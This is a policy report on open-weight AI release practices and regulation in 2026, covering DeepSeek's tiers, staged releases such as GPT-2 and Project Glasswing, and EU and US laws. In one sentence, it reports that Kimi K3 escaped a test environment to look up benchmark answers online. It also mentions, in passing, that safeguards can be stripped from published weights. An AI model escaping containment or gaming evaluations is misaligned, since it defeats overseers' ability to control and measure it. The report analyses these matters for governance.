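Liu questions whether companies will enforce their own rules once safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek's committee consists of its own staff, some from teams that benefit from a popular release. Separating the evaluators from the release team helps, but the committee still decides how to treat a doubtful result. Publishing a confidence level, or adding even one outside member with a vote, would make it harder to relax the rules unnoticed.

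A model's tier can also change when other companies release models. Any rule based on marginal risk has this problem. If rivals published one open-weight model that scored 71 for cyberattacks and another that scored 59 for manipulation, Heron would become L1 for all four dangers. DeepSeek could then publish it without a red-line analysis or a committee vote, even though Heron itself had not changed.

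The lightest tier, L1, already allows a lot. K3.1 Pro is probably among the strongest open-weight models at hacking, so a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks even if it nearly matched Mythos 5. There is a good argument for releasing such a model, since withholding it would prevent little harm while K3.1 Pro is public. But the argument depends on Moonshot having been right to publish K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's policy doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that.

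DeepSeek has some protection against this drift. Its red lines don't move when a rival publishes a model, and it records how much each release adds to cumulative risk. But it doesn't apply the red-line analysis to L1 models. DeepSeek could fix this with little extra work by applying the analysis to the strongest open-weight model every few months, whoever made it. If that model had crossed a red line, a new model would no longer qualify for L1 just by being weaker than it.

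The tiers can overlap when open-weight models catch up with closed ones. By Z.ai's own figures, its open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, while the closed Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. If those were the two reference models, a new model that scored 84% would meet the definition of L1, because it is below the strongest open-weight model, and also of L3, because it is above the closed frontier. DeepSeek should say that the stricter tier applies in such cases.

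The safety margin requirement is the best part of the policy, because demanding stronger evidence before a release is the remedy for the unilateralist's curse. But DeepSeek requires a margin only for L3 models, and few of its models will be L3 as long as they trail the closed frontier.

### What other developers do

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a more formal procedure than most other publishers of open-weight models seem to have. The table's entries for Meta and Mistral date from July 2025, so either company may have changed its practice since.

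| Developer | What it has done or published | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tested gpt-oss against fixed risk levels after hostile fine-tuning | Sets its own levels, with no outside authority to enforce them |
| Z.ai | Wrote guidance with Concordia and let approved security partners test GLM-5.3 before publishing it | The guidance is advice, and doesn't bind Z.ai |
| Moonshot | Removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data | One safeguard doesn't amount to a rule for when to publish |
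| Alibaba | Announced measures to reduce its models' hacking ability | The same |
| Meta | Published a safety framework | Released Llama 4 without a public assessment against the framework |
| Mistral | Published a framework for screening users' inputs | Didn't add tests of dangerous abilities |

ChinaTechNews describes DeepSeek's policy as the first Chinese frontier-risk policy written specifically for open-weight releases. If that is right, neither Moonshot nor Alibaba had a comparable policy when DeepSeek posted its own. They may well have internal rules, since Digitimes reports that official caution about AI risks leads Chinese companies to keep such information confidential. But rules that outsiders can't read give rivals little reason to trust that a company will hold back a dangerous model.

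A written policy doesn't guarantee much either. Meta's framework didn't commit the company to publishing its assessments, so when Llama 4 came out, outsiders couldn't tell whether Meta had followed its own rules. The public would have learned more about Llama 4 from a list of test results than it did from the framework.

Different policies can also produce inconsistent decisions about similar models. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As they acknowledge, these benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. Companies would need to run the same tests before anyone could compare their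 decisions.

### Two proposed standards

*Beyond the Binary* recommends that developers release each model as openly as they can show is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, researchers would need approval to download it, as they do for UK Biobank's medical data. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox without access to the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open release, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

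One proposal would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The developer would bear the burden of proof and would have to make a safety case, which sets out specific claims about a model, the evidence for them and the reasoning that connects the two. Under DeepSeek's rules, by contrast, the company releases an L1 model after routine tests because a stronger model is already public.

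Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after hostile changes to the weights, and the developer can publish in full. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, so hosts, defenders and governments have to deal with the consequences.

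To choose a zone, a developer weighs the model's dangers, its likely users and where they would run it against society's ability to absorb harm. Tse and colleagues argue that an ability should count as dangerous sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because no host can step in. DeepSeek's separate approvals follow the same reasoning, but its tiers depend on how a model compares with others rather than on a lower danger threshold.

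Tse and colleagues suggest that whether a model is acceptable could depend on how resilient the receiving society is. This makes sense, because a model that can attack browsers does less harm where people install updates quickly. But published weights are available everywhere at once, so a developer would have to judge by the least prepared countries, which could block almost every release, or decide how much harm to accept on those countries' behalf. The framework doesn't include a method for making that choice.

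The framework also shares a weakness with DeepSeek's policy. It recommends the heaviest checks for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter ones for models well below it. As the frontier advances, models of the same ability will get lighter checks. Tse and colleagues tell developers to review the cumulative trend, but set no date for a review and no limit that would trigger action.

Developers fall short of both proposals mostly in testing and outside review. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a carefully managed release, in which Z.ai published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. They don't say whether those evaluations included hostile fine-tuning, which their framework calls for. Within weeks of the release, researchers had used the model to build working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai may have judged that the benefits to defenders outweighed this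 danger, but nobody else can check its reasoning without a published safety case.

Concordia helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, tested DeepSeek's model at the company's request, and wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai. Shared methods make the two developers' results easier to compare, but they also mean that both companies will probably miss any danger Concordia overlooks. A second evaluator with different methods would therefore add more than another test of the same kind.

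## Releasing a model in stages

A developer can give a model to a few outside testers, then to selected defenders, then to the public as a hosted service, and publish the weights last, if at all. Under its policy, DeepSeek is to consider releasing some models' weights in stages. Moonshot and Z.ai already wait about two weeks between launching a model as a hosted service and publishing its weights. That is enough time to prepare the software that runs the model and do some testing, but too little for most defenders to fix the flaws the model can find.

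### What the early stages are for

A small group of users can find a model's faults before those faults affect everyone. Developers need this help because they cannot always predict what their models will be able to do. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but the model also scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 at exploiting them, which Z.ai had not intended.

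Early access can also give defenders a head start. If the company that maintains a browser gets a model before criminals do, it can search its own code for vulnerabilities and fix them.

The developer can also withdraw the model at any stage before it publishes the weights. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. Anthropic had no practical way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody could have switched them off worldwide if their weights had been published.

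These gains have to outweigh the benefits that people miss while they wait. Suppose p is the chance that a release would do more harm than good, H is the net harm in that case, and d is the chance that an early stage reveals the problem and the developer then stops. If people lose c in benefits for each week of delay, then even without counting the defenders' head start:

**A delay of t weeks is worthwhile if p × d × H > c × t**

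Suppose a release has a 5% chance of being harmful, the harm would be 200, and testing has a 40% chance of catching it (d = 0.4). The left side, the expected harm prevented, is then 4. If each week of delay loses 1 unit of value, a delay of up to four weeks is justified. But if the developer will publish on the promised date whatever the testers find, d is zero, and only the defenders' head start can justify the delay.

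Publishing the weights is the first step the developer can't reverse. An ordinary hosted trial can't show how the model behaves without the host's guardrails or after hostile fine-tuning, so the developer has to test that itself or give the weights to trusted testers before publishing them.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI tried staged release with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. On 14 February 2019 it described the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version with 124 million. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November.

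Each of these steps was irreversible, but OpenAI could still hold back the larger versions. Between steps it looked for misuse and worked with researchers at four outside institutions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes their work. Researchers at Cornell University found that people rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's texts, but the company considered it too unreliable to use alone.

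OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of GPT-2 being misused. This doesn't show that staging prevented misuse, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest criminals, and OpenAI could not see how people used private copies.

Meanwhile, others were reproducing the model, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would publish his own version, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published theirs on 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-weight version. Their model had 1.5 billion weights and took about $50,000 of cloud computing to train. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text.

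OpenAI kept to its plan and published its own full model 75 days later. In the meantime, withholding it did little to stop anyone who wanted a model of that size. OpenAI said it had kept to the plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. It concluded that coordination among developers was difficult but possible. Leahy's decision supports that view, but Gokaslan and Cohen's release shows that a single group can defeat such coordination.

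### Project Glasswing, 2026

OpenAI released GPT-2 in successively larger versions, whereas Anthropic gradually widened access to a single model without publishing its weights. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The first partners included technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Willison (2026) supported the restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

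Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, says that most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than human testers. At one bank, the model helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

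Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The table tracks the flaws rated high or critical.

| Stage by 22 May | Serious flaws in open-source projects |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without a full check | 530 |
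| Known to be repaired | 75 |

If the unchecked findings are as reliable as the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, so maintainers had repaired about 2% of them. Anthropic notes that it was still early in the usual 90 days for repairs and that it may have missed some unannounced repairs. But it also describes a bottleneck, with several maintainers saying they were short of time and some asking Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

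Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Help with repairs may therefore be more useful to many defenders than early access to a stronger model.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company said a general release would have to wait for safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

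A week later it launched Fable 5 to the public. Both Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. A developer can keep these restrictions in place for as long as it wants because it still holds the weights.

### When a rival releases first

Limiting access to Mythos Preview couldn't stop other developers from catching up. On 23 April, 16 days after Glasswing began, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking. When Anthropic objected in June to the US order against its models, it argued that the ability that prompted the order was already widely available, and named GPT-5.5 as an example.

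A developer's planned delay is therefore only an upper limit on the head start it can give:

**Head start = the shorter of the developer's own delay and the time until a rival releases an equivalent model**

If a developer plans a delay of 90 days and a rival releases an equivalent model after 16 days, defenders get a head start of only 16 days. GPT-5.5 only partly ended Glasswing's head start because OpenAI ran the model behind its own safeguards, but an equivalent open-weight model would have ended it completely. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro five months later.

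### From hosted service to published weights

Moonshot and Z.ai have each sold access to a new model for a short time before publishing its weights. The delays were similar in length but had different purposes.

| Model | Hosted launch | Weights published | Delay | Main known purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July | 11 days | Preparing hosts and software |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 25 August | 11 days | Testing and strengthening safeguards |
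| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November | 12 days | Unclear |

Moonshot AI said at K3's launch that it was working with hosting companies and open-source maintainers "to align technical details and ensure a reliable rollout". It did not mention safety tests. The technical preparation succeeded, since both vLLM and SGLang could run the model on the day the weights came out.

The UK and US governments used the delay to test K3 and published their results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated network. In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 completed every step in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

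Moonshot published the weights on schedule. The decision was defensible if Moonshot based it on the comparison with closed models, but K3 was also better at these tasks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. The agencies could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and UK AISI planned to run its fuller set once the weights were public. By the time those results arrived, Moonshot could no longer respond by withholding the model. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

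Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and selected security partners would use the model in controlled settings first. Z.ai called this "a staged approach to release" in a post quoted by traeai. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after publication.

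noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article by an Italian technology company, dates the weights to 25 August, three days ahead of Z.ai's deadline. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the same hacking scores as Z.ai had announced at launch and describes no safety tests or repairs from the intervening days. Z.ai therefore probably didn't reduce the model's hacking ability, although it may have improved the guardrails on its hosted service. The partners may also have found problems that Z.ai kept confidential. Without a published account, outsiders can't tell whether the tests could have changed the decision.

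Z.ai did add one control through the licence. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it sells access to GLM-5.3 as a model service. The review could improve safeguards at the largest hosts, but it doesn't cover smaller ones and wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy.

Moonshot's main known precaution for K3.1 Pro was filtering hacking material out of the training data before the hosted launch. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did not want the model to extend what freely available models could do. In Moonshot's own test, the filtered model scored about five points below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have taken the lead.

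Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. It isn't clear whether the company tested or changed anything in the 12 days before then. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips, so hosts were probably preparing again. The British government's finding that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking didn't come out until December, about a month after the weights.

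In all three cases, the developer announced the date in advance. A fixed date helps hosts prepare, but it makes stopping the release more embarrassing and more costly. Developers could instead promise to publish a set number of days after an outside tester delivers its results, if those results meet a stated standard.

### How long defenders need

The delays are short compared with the work that defenders have to do.

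| Delay or task | Time |
|---|---|
| Hosted launch to weights for K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 days |
| Writing a repair for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks on average |
| Customary wait between a repair and publication of the flaw | About 45 days |
| Customary limit before publishing an unrepaired flaw | 90 days |
| First GPT-2 release to the full model | 264 days |
| First COVID-19 vaccines, from genome to approval | About 11 months |

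The wait after a repair gives users time to install it. If a security team takes a week to find a flaw, the maintainers take two weeks to repair it, and users get 45 days to update, the whole process takes 66 days. That is about six times as long as the delay for K3 or GLM-5.3. For a browser that updates itself every week, the process might take only 28 days, which is still more than twice as long as the delay for either model.

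This comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai, because some defenders already had access to Mythos Preview. If noze's date is right, Glasswing's first partners had 140 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, enough to find and repair many flaws and distribute the fixes. Z.ai's extra 11 days mattered little to them. A small software company with no earlier access had much less time to prepare.

In biology, a two-week delay is too short to develop a vaccine, and even a year might not help if nobody knew which pathogen to prepare for. Early access might still help officials improve the screening of DNA orders or find dangerous answers that the developer should prevent. So for a model that could seriously help someone make a pathogen, the option to stop the release matters more than the extra time to prepare.

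### Who gets access first

Staged access lets a private company decide who can defend themselves first, and critics suspect that companies use this power to protect their sales. When Anthropic did not sign the industry letter supporting open weights, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley said it was reluctant because open models compete "with their corporate economic strategy". The Next Web calls Anthropic's preference for keeping models with a few accountable companies coherent but "extremely convenient".

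The flaws Anthropic's partners found are real, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping weights private. Z.ai also gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, although it intended to publish the weights. A company can therefore have a reason to use staged access even when it isn't protecting a closed model.

Access also differs between countries. The first Glasswing partners that Constellation Research names are all American. Anthropic later added organisations in other countries, but the US order of 12 June showed how easily they could lose access. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter demanding its reversal, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models.

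Supporters of selective access can reply that its benefits reach people who never use the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker run a convincing fake website for a bank. The repair protects anyone who installs it, in any country. But these repairs don't fix flaws in software that only one organisation uses, such as a national tax system. A government that wants to check that kind of system needs its own access to a model, and only published weights give it access that a foreign government can't later cut off.

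Large companies also tend to get access first. This makes sense when a developer can vet only a few dozen partners, because one repair at Microsoft or Apple can protect many customers. But Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 partners in June, at most 0.2% of that number.

Developers can help some open-source projects without giving them direct access to a model. Anthropic scans open-source projects itself, and Z.ai offers to scan maintainers' public code with a GLM model. The maintainers still have to check and repair what the models find. Paying for that work would help small projects more than adding them to an access list would.

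## What governments require, restrict and propose

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Existing laws mostly require large developers to test their models, describe their precautions and report accidents. American state laws apply only above high levels of training compute and revenue, so they probably don't cover most of the strongest Chinese open-weight models. Governments have therefore also tried to influence who uses a published model, which chips and data are used to train the next one, and whether users have a good alternative.

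| What the measure acts on | Whom it binds | Effect on weights already public | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: testing and reporting laws | Developers above a threshold | Almost none | Little, because the laws are new |
| The user: bans on Chinese models | Agencies and companies that obey the law | Limits lawful use in one country | None that it stops criminals |
| The inputs: chips and distillation | Chip sellers, cloud companies and their customers | None | Some signs of delay |
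| The supply: support for domestic models | Nobody | Offers users a substitute | Early and mixed |
| The developer: orders from Beijing | Chinese companies | None on copies abroad | Untested |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers developers anywhere in the world that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, including as a direct download. Article 53 requires them to prepare technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If a developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and a description of the architecture, it needs only the copyright policy and the summary.

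A developer loses this exemption if its model poses "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to developers of both open-weight and closed models, although protecting weights against theft makes little sense once anyone can download them.

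Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model also doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence requires some commercial users to get separate permission. K3's licence requires this of larger companies that sell access to models, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify even if it were below the compute threshold.

The formula for training compute gives a rough idea of which models the thresholds cover. California's threshold is ten times the EU's.

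| Model | Estimated training compute | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California threshold (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, pre-training only | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Below |
| Kimi K3, if pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Grok 4 (closed) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

The EU counts the computation used in all stages of training together. After pre-training, V4-Pro needed only 3% more computation to pass the EU's threshold, so it almost certainly passed it. The EU's rules therefore probably cover the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

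The Act can do little about weights that are already public. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can remove only its own download page. Under the guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of V4-Pro's pre-training would cost about $6 million. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, says people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars of computing. Someone who does so would stay far below the EU's threshold.

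The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is too early to know how well enforcement will work against a Chinese start-up with no offices or customers in Europe. A developer might also try to avoid the Act by excluding Europeans in its licence, as Tencent used to do, while leaving the files where Europeans can download them.

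### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and makes no exception for open weights. A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how it tests for and reduces catastrophic risks. The law protects employees who report dangers. It lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but does not let the state stop a release.

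New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says the act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits could help with open-weight models if auditors examined the release decision before publication. Incident reports will help less, because a developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

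These laws probably don't apply to Moonshot. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP in pre-training, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue had only just passed $200 million in May. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba far exceed the laws' revenue threshold, but California's law imposes duties on them only if they have also trained a model above the compute threshold.

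Legislators had sensible reasons for these thresholds. A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance but has to test the model to learn what it can do, and a high threshold spares universities and start-ups the paperwork. But compute is a poor guide to danger when developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less of it. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking in the British government's tests, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may not cover it.

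### Federal testing and the White House accord

In early June 2026, President Trump ordered a system for testing frontier models before release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials drew up a voluntary framework but decided not to publish it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers, and the government may classify the benchmarks behind that decision. The public therefore can't check the threshold or see which "trusted partners" get early access. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

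When Trump administration officials showed their AI framework to AI companies on 4 August, it exempted open-weight models, but the officials said they might extend it to cover them (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that nothing in the text restricts open models once they are public. Even a wider framework would have little influence on Chinese developers. American companies may cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces", but a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that China "doesn't care about that".

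The exemption doesn't stop the government from testing open-weight models. CAISI has assessed several, including K3 before its weights were released. But Moonshot could ignore the results, and CAISI had no power to delay the release.

On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord calls for internal controls on dangerous abilities, a dedicated safety team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to form the teams and hire the auditors.

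None of these commitments is specific to open weights, but they could affect the open releases of Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. For example, an auditor could ask whether a company had tested a model after hostile fine-tuning. The accord also calls for systems that block models from launching cyberattacks. A company can run such a system on its hosted service but can't make people who download the weights do the same. Neither Amazon, the leading American publisher of open-weight models, nor any Chinese developer has signed the accord.

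### The proposed ban of July 2026

Some American officials wanted to restrict the use of Chinese models long before K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts in 2025. The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over supply chains. Security officials considered a public warning. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would slow innovation stopped all four.

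The liability proposal would have partly addressed harm to outsiders by giving an American host a financial reason to check a model and monitor its users. But it would not have made the developer in Beijing pay for any of the harm, and it would not have covered people who ran the weights privately.

K3's launch on 16 July revived the idea of a ban. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that senior officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. The officials included the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and the Commerce secretary.

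Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that the government could hardly enforce an outright ban on files that people had already downloaded. Banning cloud companies from hosting the models would be easier to enforce, because most people who use a model of K3's size rely on a host. It would also deprive Moonshot of computing capacity and licence income. But foreign hosts could still offer the models, and anyone in the US with a large enough server could still run them.

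The Entity List is a weaker tool than its supporters suggest. Axios' source said that listing a company would effectively bar Americans from using its models without a licence, but Z.ai's listing has not kept them from using its weights. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 under its other name, Zhipu, and has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in. The listing does make it harder for Z.ai to buy American chips.

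### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, twenty-five companies published an open letter against restrictions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* notes that several of them, including Meta, Mistral and Arcee, already published weights. OpenAI and Google joined within days. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the text of the letter.

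The signatories argue that open weights let universities and small businesses build on advanced models without training their own, and let customers use an expensive frontier model only when a task requires it. Customers can also change suppliers without losing what they have built. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer can't control a released model or easily trace modified versions. But they say that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

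The letter never mentions China, although the threat to Chinese models prompted it. It also doesn't explain when a restriction would stop being premature. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for harms that start small and that governments can respond to quickly, but it's risky for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be a pandemic.

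Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei replied on the company's website on 27 July that Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He is most worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do in secret without releasing any weights. His second worry is misuse by criminals and terrorists, who "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban on American companies would therefore address neither danger.

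Amodei wants the US to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two texts agree on more than the debate about them suggested.

| Question | The open letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Should the US ban open-weight models? | No | No |
| Do open weights help customers and competition? | Yes | Yes, at least for some uses |
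| What should happen about distillation? | Targeted action against unlawful copying | Targeted action against large-scale operations |
| Does wide access favour defenders? | Yes | Perhaps the opposite, especially in biology |
| Should the law require tests before release? | Doesn't address it | Yes, for all sufficiently capable models |
| Should the US restrict chip exports? | Doesn't address it | Yes |
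| Should the government fund shared resources? | Yes | Doesn't address it |

Their most important disagreement is about mandatory testing. Amodei presents tests as an alternative to deciding in advance whether open models are dangerous. But tests protect people only if developers must act when a model fails. If a developer can't remove the model's dangerous abilities, that would mean keeping the weights private. A company could therefore oppose a general ban on open weights and still support a law that blocks particular releases. Neither text explains what result should block a release, or who should decide.

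A US testing law could cover American developers and American hosts of foreign models, but it couldn't stop Moonshot from posting its weights in China. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and China took part.

Both sides have money at stake. Forlini (2026) points out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and may need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit, a software company that signed, buys access to models and welcomes the price pressure from Chinese ones. OpenAI sells closed models but may fear giving the government more power over which models companies can offer. Nvidia also loses sales in China when the US tightens the chip controls that Amodei wants.

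Anthropic would benefit from Amodei's measures too. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation protects its main product. Large companies can also afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that such laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months, but did not name any of them. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei publicly rejected a ban, which would have helped the company most directly because K3 is a much cheaper rival to Claude Fable.

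### From a general ban to government purchasing

The administration retreated after the protest. By mid-October it had not banned Chinese open-weight models or added more of their developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Efforts to restrict the models' use moved to government purchasing, where the US can set conditions without regulating every company.

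| Measure | Whom it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order against DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies | Issued in October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies, and companies that sell them software | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Proposed, not law in mid-October |
| The House chairmen's recommendations | Federal contractors and operators of sensitive infrastructure | Published on 20 November |
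| General ban on commercial use | All American companies | Considered in July, not adopted |

The Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Zhou explains that the FIREWALL Act would go further and bar agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted Chinese model, even if an American company made the software. Agencies would also have to remove existing products, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

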